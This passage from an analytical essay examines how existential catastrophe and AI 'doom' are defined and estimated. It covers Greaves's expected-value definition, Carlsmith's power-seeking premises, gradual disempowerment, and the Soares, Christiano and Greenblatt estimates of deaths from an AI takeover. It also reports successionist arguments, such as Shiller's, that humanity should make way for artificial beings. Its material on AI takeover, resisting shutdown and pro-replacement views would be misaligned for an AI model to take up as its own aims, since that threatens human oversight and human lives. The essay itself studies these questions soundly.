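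Because the test measures each loss as a fraction of the remaining expected value, it can also give odd results when several losses follow one another. If a regime destroyed 99% of expected value and a later event destroyed the remaining 1%, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count two existential catastrophes. But if 20 events in a row each permanently removed 10% of the remaining expected value, none would count, even with α at 0.5, although only about 12% of the original value would be left. Capturing that loss would require treating the whole decline as a single event.

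Greaves's preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. She considers a deliberately unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants. After 2200, everything returns to normal. With enough victims, this could lower expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves would exclude it because the disasters people worry about make the whole future worse, and a narrower definition keeps attention on those.

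### A regime that might fall

In her own version of Example B, *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. The chance that somebody overthrows it is about 1%.

Whether the takeover destroys humanity's potential depends on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, the takeover does not destroy it, because people could still overthrow the regime and reach that future. Greaves adds that on this reading even extinction might not reduce our potential, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle put everyone back, atom by atom.

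Expected value gives a more sensible answer. If the future was worth 100 units before the takeover, life under the regime is worth no more than extinction, and overthrowing the regime would restore everything, then the expected value is now

(0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 100) = 1

About 99% of the value is lost, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even with α at 0.9. The figure depends on how bad the regime is. If life under it kept 20% of the future's value, the loss would be about 79%, and the takeover would count only at the lower α.

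Greaves considers one more reading, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. She rejects it because it implies that a world under a permanent dictatorship has lost very little potential if the dictator could simply resign. Permanent dictatorships are disasters, she argues, precisely because people in them do not follow the best course. Having rejected these readings, she thinks "potential" can only sensibly mean expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say so.

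### What happened and what was to be expected

Suppose the 1% chance is realized, and humanity flourishes after thirty years of tyranny. The takeover was not an existential catastrophe under an *ex post* definition, which depends on what actually follows, but it was one under an *ex ante* definition, which depends on what could be expected at the time. Under the *ex ante* definition, the escape was what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential *eucatastrophe*, an event that greatly increases expected value.

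This choice can change a probability of doom. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide dictatorship this century, and a 40% chance that people would overthrow it. As before, a permanent regime is worth nothing and its overthrow restores everything. If we judge by what actually follows, the risk is 6%, because 60% of such regimes would last. If we judge by expectations, every takeover destroys a little under 60% of expected value, so the risk is 10% when α is 0.5. When α is 0.9, no takeover counts as existential, although a later event that ended the hope of escape would.

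Almost anything we do affects who is born later, so under an ex post definition even a trivial act can be an existential catastrophe. Helping someone across the road would be one if it led, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent world dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not obviously wrong. Nobody could have predicted the dictatorship, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster, so calling the act a catastrophe wouldn't give anyone a reason to behave differently.

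Under ex ante definitions, the discovery of a catastrophe can count as the catastrophe itself. In *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms. People reasonably hope to overthrow the regime, but powerful AI has made it permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Then everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only informed people of it.

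Suppose that before the discovery people put the chance of overthrow at 60%, which made the expected value of the future 60 units. After the discovery, the expected value falls to nearly zero. If p_C in the formula stands for the probabilities people would have after learning that C had happened (called *conditioning* on C), the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe because it removes nearly all the expected value.

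Greaves avoids this with *counterfactual imaging*, which means taking each way the world might be and working out what would follow if the discovery happened there, with the past unchanged. If the regime is vulnerable, it would still be vulnerable after the discovery, and the evidence of its permanence would be misleading. The chance of overthrow therefore stays at 60% and the expected value stays at 60 units, so the discovery causes no loss. Some decision theorists use the same method for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a choice is evidence of a good outcome but does not help cause it.

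Events that everyone already knows about need different treatment. If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010, a person's probabilities in 2023 would already account for it, so supposing that it happened would not change them. Greaves suggests, as one solution, using the probabilities from before the takeover.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of probability to use. Greaves prefers the probabilities that the evidence supports, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective ones in mind. Bostrom argued in 2002 that risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created. Similarly, if advanced AI turns out to have been easy to control all along, under his usage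 it would still make sense to say that there was a serious risk in 2026.

### What forecasters can use

The Forecasting Research Institute's team originally wanted a definition closer to Ord's. They dropped it because they could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an unrecoverable dystopia had arrived or humanity's long-term potential had been destroyed. Their advisers who were worried about AI risk thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger.

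This seems a reasonable compromise if the disasters AI might cause would mostly kill people or wreck the economy. It works badly for a takeover by AI systems that want a large economy and have no particular reason to kill everyone. The countable definitions can also include outcomes that many people would not mind. If humanity voluntarily shrank to 900,000 people who lived superbly for a million years, that would count as an unrecoverable collapse.

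Definitions based on value cover both cases correctly, but only according to whoever supplies the values. If one person puts existential catastrophe at 5% and another at 30%, nobody could tell from later events whose estimate was closer unless the two had already agreed on V and α. It therefore seems better to ask forecasters about specific outcomes, including takeovers and dictatorships as well as deaths, and to let readers decide how bad each would be. This is harder than asking about population, since someone has to specify what a takeover is, but it doesn't require forecasters to agree about ethics.

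### Whose values

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the value-based definitions are too ambiguous for rigorous risk assessment and rest on the morality of a small minority. They call this morality the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, which values exploring forms of life beyond the human; total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being; and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the far future.

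Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Their clearest example of an unrepresentative result is Bostrom's treatment of stagnation. He would put a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be correct, but they think a field that affects everyone should not rely on one such view alone.

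The objection is strongest against Bostrom, who builds technological maturity into his classification. Ord and Cotton-Barratt leave "value" and "potential" open, and Ord gives five reasons to care about existential catastrophe: the people alive when it strikes, the future that would be lost, our debts to past generations, the virtues of a prudent civilisation, and the possibility that we are the only intelligent life in the universe. Cremer and Kemp reply that these reasons give people with many different moral theories grounds to care about extinction, but not to accept strong longtermism. They also think that leaving value open can hide moral assumptions, whereas Bostrom's readers can at least see which values they are being asked to accept. For instance, Ord lists a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but people who mainly value virtue, freedom or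 equality might not see why it has to be one.

Cremer and Kemp also find a circularity in Ord's plan for humanity. Ord wants us to make existential risk very low before holding a "long reflection" about which future would be best. But it is hard to know which risks threaten our potential before deciding what our potential is. Someone who hopes to overcome human biology may see slower technological progress as a threat, while someone else may see faster progress as the threat. Cremer and Kemp accept that the problem is much smaller for extinction, which most people would agree we should avoid, and for events such as an asteroid strike that would rule out many plausibly good futures.

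The complaint about ambiguity is partly about thresholds. Cremer and Kemp ask how severe the destruction must be, how much expected value must be lost, and how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves's formula, published two years later, partly answers these questions. Choosing a value for α sets how large the loss must be, and the expected value already includes the chance of recovery. But Greaves deliberately leaves α open because she thinks the concept is vague, and the formula doesn't specify what V should be, so two analysts could follow it exactly and classify the same event differently.

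Cremer and Kemp would rather have scientists study what might cause global catastrophes and human extinction, with the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society examined separately. They note that the media have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

Greaves doubts that a definition without moral terms would help people who disagree about values. With a purely descriptive definition, they would agree on which events are existential catastrophes but not on how bad those are, while with an evaluative one they would agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but still dispute which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage either way. For scientific work, she suggests using the evaluative concept to choose which events matter, such as AI-enabled lock-in, and then analysing those events in less loaded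 terms. In practice, this would be quite close to the separation Cremer and Kemp want, though she does not mention them.

Greaves's formula makes the moral assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some people reject this because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. Suppose someone thinks the expected value of the future is −100 units and that extinction would bring it to zero. The loss from extinction is then −100, and the threshold for an existential catastrophe is half of that, or −50. An event that changed nothing would involve a loss of 0, which is greater than −50, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves recognises that her definitions pick out very bad events only if extinction is one of them. Anyone who disagrees would need a different benchmark. She leaves open what it should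 be, since that probably depends on why they think extinction would not be so bad.

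## When does losing control count, and would it mean that everyone dies?

Many people who give a p(doom) include futures in which people survive but no longer decide what happens. However, they do not all mean the same thing by loss of control, and they disagree about how likely it is that everyone would die as a result.

### To machines, by degrees, or to other people

In the most familiar scenario, AI systems with goals of their own seize power against their developers' wishes. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines a takeover as the seizure of effectively all power by AI systems that act egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other group of humans controls. The definition excludes AI systems that gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals, even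 if they buy up the world and leave very little for anyone else.

Scribner reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing AI systems cannot make humanity lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that needs no seizure of power, sudden jump in what AI can do or coordination among AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. But they think it may matter more that none of these systems can run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever run without them.

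In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so the economy depends mostly on people, both as workers and as buyers. If AI does the work for less, people lose their wages and buy less, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Firms that keep close human oversight also lose business to firms that don't.

Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the spread of schooling and political rights. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to voters, even if it still held elections. Dependence on people has also limited harmful ideologies, which tended to disappear along with the followers they ruined. AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation after its human believers were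 gone.

People might notice this and try to stop it, for instance by voting for laws that reserve jobs for humans. But companies that profit from replacing people would have more and more money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process, and that making each AI system do what its developers intend would not be enough.

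Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to 2%. People would be twice as rich but have almost no influence over what the economy does. They call this *relative disempowerment* and consider it an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They think this could plausibly lead to extinction without violence.

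AI could also let a few people rule everyone else. Even autocrats have needed some popular support, because soldiers, officials and workers could refuse to cooperate, but AI might replace all of them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post on ways that AI could lead to very bad outcomes, puts rule by AI in the same category as rule by "a small group of unelected humans" and says that neither would be a good future, even if people were materially well off. The post therefore raises concerns about safety measures that would restrict advanced AI to a few organisations or hand more control to a supposedly good AI. Measures that reduce the risk of an AI takeover could increase the risk of a takeover by people.

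### Who has to lose power, and compared with what

Suppose a general and a thousand followers used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else permanently. Humans, as a species, would still be in charge of the Earth, but nearly every human would have lost power. This would not be an AI takeover, because the AI systems would be doing what some people wanted. It would be disempowerment if "humans lose the ability to decide" refers to most members of the species, but not if it refers to the species as a whole.

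An estimate's headline may not show that it excludes the general. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The general rules nearly all of humanity, but a footnote excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was asking only about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

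Carlsmith also required the disempowerment to be unintentional. He wrote that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right path for humanity, provided that people choose it "on purpose, with full knowledge". In gradual disempowerment, people might freely choose every step, such as letting an AI system run a company or advise a minister, without anyone choosing the result. This would probably count as unintentional, because people would lack full knowledge, but his argument would still not cover it if no AI system had sought power.

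The starting point matters too, because most people have very little say over the course of the world today. If disempowerment means that an ordinary person has almost no influence on the largest decisions, it happened long ago. If it means that people lose influence they have now, heads of government and owners of large companies have the most to lose, and a peasant under a dictatorship could hardly be disempowered at all.

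It makes more sense to compare what people can do collectively before and after a loss of control, because neither reading captures what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Peasants without a vote still have a little power as a group, since the regime needs them to grow food and their sons to serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst states in history relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

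Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a collective standard of this kind. In their failure-mode analysis, which traces how a disaster could unfold and which safeguards would have to fail, permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses both meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. People can keep their influence without supervising every decision, but they must be able to challenge decisions and change the arrangements. A country that let AI run its power grid would depend on AI, but it would not be disempowered if it could still replace the system.

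Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). They acknowledge that this leaves open how influence is spread among people, and that deciding whose interests matter is partly a value judgement. For example, the general's world would score close to 1 if the number measured humans' total influence, but close to 0 if it measured a typical person's influence.

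### When there is no decisive moment

In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) as an example of the conventional view, which treats existential risk from AI as *decisive*. On that view, a superintelligence acts, and humanity dies or permanently loses its potential. Kasirzadeh argues that this view overlooks *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually discuss these harms as ethical or social problems with AI, and none of them looks existential when it happens.

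*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in similar terms, as minor disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In its example, AI displaces people from their jobs until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. There is no single dangerous system to fix in that case, so managing the risk would depend in large part on controlling how AI enters the economy and making sure that people's needs are met.

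Kasirzadeh's account involves a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues don't need one, because in their account human influence could dwindle without ending in an event that anyone would call a catastrophe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, faults both accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while humans lose their power. Mass unemployment, for example, might bring down governments or wreck the supply chains that produce computer chips, and AI progress might then stall while people still had the power to change course. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the losses would come slowly enough, and with enough prosperity, that nobody would revolt in time.

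Gradual loss of control is also hard to date. Suppose people's influence declines between 2030 and 2080, and historians could not name the year in which the loss became irreversible. Even someone confident that this will happen could not clearly say how likely humanity is to lose control by 2050. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a low chance of recovery does not make a loss permanent, and that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove recovery is impossible.

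A forecaster who begins by asking about a great disaster will miss the gradual cases altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki show this by splitting the total. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let E be any permanent outcome that counts as existential. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E, given C) + P(E without C)

They put no numbers into this formula. If, for illustration, the chance of such a catastrophe is 20%, and one in ten of these catastrophes ends in an existential outcome, the first term is 2%. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total is 7%, but a forecaster who considered only catastrophes would report 2%.

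### Carlsmith's sixth premise

Carlsmith's estimate shows where a definition can enter a calculation. He split the argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
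| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
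| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. The first five premises are about what will happen, and together give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. The sixth is about whether that outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith loosely followed Ord's definition but invited readers to use their own, and admitted that he had not thought very much about this premise.

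A reader might give the sixth premise 50%, perhaps because they think AI systems in charge of the world are as likely as not to make something good of it. The total then falls to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.027

or about 2.7%. This reader would report roughly half of Carlsmith's risk while agreeing with him about the chance that AI systems permanently take power from nearly everyone.

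Carlsmith considers one argument for a lower figure, that sufficiently intelligent systems might all come to pursue what is truly good. He finds it unconvincing because an AI programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He acknowledges other grounds for optimism, such as the possibility that the AI systems would be conscious and have pleasant lives.

The sixth premise can only lower the total, by at most 5.4 percentage points. Uncertainty about the facts can change the result much more. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also thought the 5% should be a percentage point or two higher, to allow for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises.

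Widening the range of causes can matter as much as changing the sixth premise. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, assumes that somebody develops AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities across all domains) by 2070 and estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 6%. Including other AGI-related catastrophes, such as existential risks that AI makes worse, doubles the estimate to about 12%.

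In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but it gives no new figures for the separate premises. If he still put the sixth premise at 95%, his estimate of the chance of permanent disempowerment must have risen above 10.5%. A reader who accepted that estimate but put the sixth premise at 50% would now get a total above 5.3%.

Carlsmith gave his most recent figure in November 2025, shortly before starting work on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". He did not say by when this might happen or limit the claim to AI systems that seek power, and in the same passage he mentioned "extinction or full-scale disempowerment". Because "double-digit" covers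 everything from 10% to 99%, we can't tell whether his estimate had risen since 2022.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

A person who counts only extinction as doom would need a different sixth premise, namely that everyone dies if AI takes over. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose position Bensinger and colleagues describe, state their view on this in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

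Soares had set out the basic reasoning in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI would have uses for the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, both of which people need, and it could take all of it. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival to it, so the AI would have a reason not to leave them alone. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and which remain because some people like having them around. He thinks that getting an AI to care about us even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

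Christiano objected in a comment under the post that Soares should have put numbers on the argument. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion, or one in a trillion. Even a very slight preference for keeping us alive, or for killing us, would then outweigh the gain. For comparison, he calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and avoiding harm to strangers they mostly don't care about. He could not think of a plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all.

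Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, where he took Soares to be saying something like 99%. He saw conflict as the main danger and thought simple indifference was a less likely cause of these deaths. AI systems at war with one another might be unable to accept even a short delay for our sake, and weaker systems might kill many people in order to win.

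In his replies, Soares conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, as people who protect nature might redesign it to suit their own tastes, and he counts being replaced by an imitation as being killed. He also said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting some small future, perhaps in an alien zoo, but this possibility hardly mattered to him next to losing the rest of the universe. Another commenter answered that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die ought to have good evidence.

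### Greenblatt's numbers

Greenblatt gives the fullest set of estimates, which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks that if misaligned AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance of literal extinction and the expected death toll is about 50% of the people alive at the time.

He begins with the AI systems' industrial growth, which would kill everyone if they had no reason to prevent it. Keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month and cost well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use. He gives about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight reason to pay this, either because they cared a little themselves or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He also sees about a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. The systems might be impatient, or locked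 in a race with one another, or they might never get round to it. This gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that a slight reason exists and is enough. Allowing for stronger motives, and for AI systems that don't want rapid growth, he ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt adds about 5% for extinction during the takeover itself, or soon afterwards to secure it, and 4% for AI systems that actively want people dead. The total is close to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

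(0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

This figure is an average of very different outcomes, some of which kill everyone and some almost no one, so it is not a forecast that half of humanity will die.

In an earlier comment under Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that, if so, it would kill everyone. Together, these imply a 33% chance of extinction if there is a takeover. He later lowered the first figure from 50% to about 20%. A reader who shared many of his intuitions gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care about us even slightly, compared with Greenblatt's 85%.

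The argument that an AI would spare us because doing so takes only a tiny share of its resources also depends on how the AI values large amounts of things. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, and would give up at most one star for every thousand people saved. It would give up about eight million stars to save all eight billion of us. If saving us took a billionth of what it can reach, or a hundred billion stars, it would let everyone die. It would probably decide differently if each extra galaxy mattered less to it than the one before, as an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. Human spending on good causes is weak evidence about AI unless AI systems resemble us in this respect.

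Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dying. If everyone freely chose to become a digital copy and gave up their body, no *Homo sapiens* would be left, but Greenblatt would not call that extinction. If AI systems rewired everyone's brain to make people approve of the AI systems, billions of *Homo sapiens* would still be alive, but he would treat them all as dead and humanity as extinct. He also allows up to 300 years after the takeover for the last person to die.

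### Could AI kill everyone in the first place?

Greenblatt and Soares are discussing AI systems that already have all the power they need. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction at all. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns to him than AI doom. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, RAND concluded that extinction through AI is possible but extremely difficult. Nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause extinction, and pandemics were a bigger threat. Vermeer called for stronger safety measures, though he did not think AI research should be shut down.

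This is some evidence against a sudden disaster that leaves no survivors. It is much less relevant to what would happen after a takeover, when AI systems might remake the planet over decades and nobody could stop them.

Sienicki and Sienicki reach a compatible conclusion for different reasons. They write that showing AI could wreck the world's institutions does not show that it could cause extinction, because people live all over the world, depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and can sometimes adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no one would survive. Even a population that could no longer have children would not be extinct while its members were alive, and technology might conceivably help them. Sienicki and Sienicki explain what a case for extinction has to prove, but they do not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is or show that the case fails.

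Putting Greenblatt's 25% in place of Carlsmith's sixth premise gives a rough idea of how much depends on the answer:

5.4% × 25% ≈ 1.4%

Someone who thought a takeover was 95% likely to kill everyone would put the chance of extinction at 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's figure for existential catastrophe. The combination is only approximate, because Carlsmith's disempowerment and Greenblatt's takeover are slightly different events, and some of the deaths Greenblatt has in mind could come long after 2070.

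## If successors replace us, is that a catastrophe?

AI systems that took over and killed everyone would do a terrible wrong to the people they killed, whatever they built afterwards. Whether the future would also lose most of its value depends on what kind of *successor* replaced humanity as the main intelligent agent on Earth.

Suppose AI systems murdered eight billion people and then filled the galaxy with minds that lived long, happy lives. The murders would be the worst crime in history, but the future might contain more well-being than humans would have produced. Now suppose people contentedly stopped having children and left the planet to machines that felt nothing. Perhaps nobody would have been wronged, but no one would be left whose life could go well or badly.

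### Killed, dwindled or changed

A population can shrink to nothing without anyone dying early. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to shrink to one person, and about 21 generations to fall below 5,000, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's cut-off for extinction. Even if everybody stopped having children tomorrow, the last person might live another 120 years, so neither decline would count as extinction by 2100.

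Whether a decline like this wrongs anyone depends on how it happens. People who freely prefer small families have no complaint against anybody, but people might well have one if companies designed AI companions to keep them from forming families, or if the last generation grew old with no one to look after it.

People could also change into something else, through genetic enhancement or by uploading their minds to computers. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain one thin layer at a time. The patient stays awake and checks that each simulated layer feels the same as the original before the surgeon removes the original. By the end the skull is empty and the body dies. Moravec thought the patient would survive, because he thought a person was a pattern, not the material that carries it. Someone who thinks people cannot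 outlive their bodies would say that the surgeon had killed the patient and made a copy, and that giving everyone on Earth the operation would kill eight billion people.

The word "successionism", which journalists now use for the wish to see AI replace us, tends to obscure the difference between changing and being displaced. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley don't want new AI systems to displace humans but hope to become digital beings themselves. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive superintelligence. Torres also separates people who want posthumans to replace us from people who expect the two to coexist, but thinks coexistence would not last, because posthumans would find us useless and in the way. That prediction faces the objection Christiano made to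 Soares, that keeping humans alive would use only a minute share of such beings' resources.

### Who would welcome a successor

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over from humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). When former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox reporter Sigal Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so, in a sense, the human spirit would live on.

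The physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites this recollection. It also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people believe AI should replace us but that those few hold positions of great influence.

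Musk, who disagreed with Page in 2015, wrote on X in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (reproduced in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software, and Musk had for years compared humanity to one as a warning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented the post as a new and more hopeful use of the phrase by someone who still worries about AI safety. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That reading goes beyond what Musk wrote, because he didn't say whether people would still be around, and a bootloader normally stays on the computer after it has done its job.

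In June 2025, a *New York Times* columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that the columnist remarked on it. He then said yes, and explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares this hope to the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists. But Thiel was describing voluntary change, and his answer gives little indication of what he would think of AI systems that displaced people.

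A larger group expects or accepts that AI will rule, though it could do so without replacing humans. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a big AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He did not want this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo has estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover, according to Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026). *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak among those who reject a handover.

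*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of replacement. People who build a technology that could kill everyone feel a painful tension, and believing that our replacement would be good is one way to relieve it. This may be true of some of them, but a comforting belief can also be correct, so the arguments for replacement still need an answer.

### The case for making way

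Moravec called intelligent machines the children of our minds. He expected them to inherit our culture instead of our genes, and he thought we would benefit from their work for a while and then fade away like aged parents. But parents can step back contentedly because they know their children are people who can live well, and it is disputed whether machines could.

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*, supplies an argument where Moravec had mostly offered a picture. It can be set out as follows:

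1. If we can make future generations much better off at a fairly low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and use fewer resources.
3. We could let humanity come to an end gently, at a fairly low cost to the people alive at the time.
4. So, once we can create such beings, we should let humanity end and devote the Earth's resources to them.

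Shiller rules out replacing humanity by force or suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He does not claim that anyone has a duty to take part, and he would not stop people from having children. He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species.

To defend the first premise, he starts from a widely accepted principle that it is wrong to enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Heating the planet for economic gain is an example. But climate policy also affects who meets whom and which children they have. Suppose one policy leads to a population with an average well-being of 50, and another to entirely different people with an average of 80. The people at 50 cannot complain that the first policy made them worse off,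 because without it they would not exist. If choosing that policy is still wrong, it must be because we should not choose the worse-off population when we could have the better-off one. This reason applies just as much to choosing between humans at 50 and artificial beings at 80.

The weight of the argument falls on an assumption behind this step, that one population can stand in for another so long as its members' lives go at least as well. This is part of what may be called the *impartial welfare view*, on which well-being counts equally whoever has it, so conscious successors can carry the value of the future. Shiller recognises that a sceptic could deny that our value is so easy to replace. He considers several reasons for denying it and rejects them:

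- *Struggle and imperfection make life meaningful.* Then we could give artificial beings the right amount of both. Evolution is unlikely to have given us the ideal amount by luck, and nobody thinks themselves fortunate to be prone to cancer.
- *Medicine could perfect humans instead.* Repairing bodies that nobody designed to be repaired will probably be harder than starting afresh, and each human would still need farmland and living space.
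- *Humans add to the world's diversity.* Artificial beings could vary far more than humans do, and a token number of people could live on in small communities.

The last reply changes the proposal more than Shiller suggests, because if a few small communities of humans survive, there is no literal extinction, although there might be threshold extinction.

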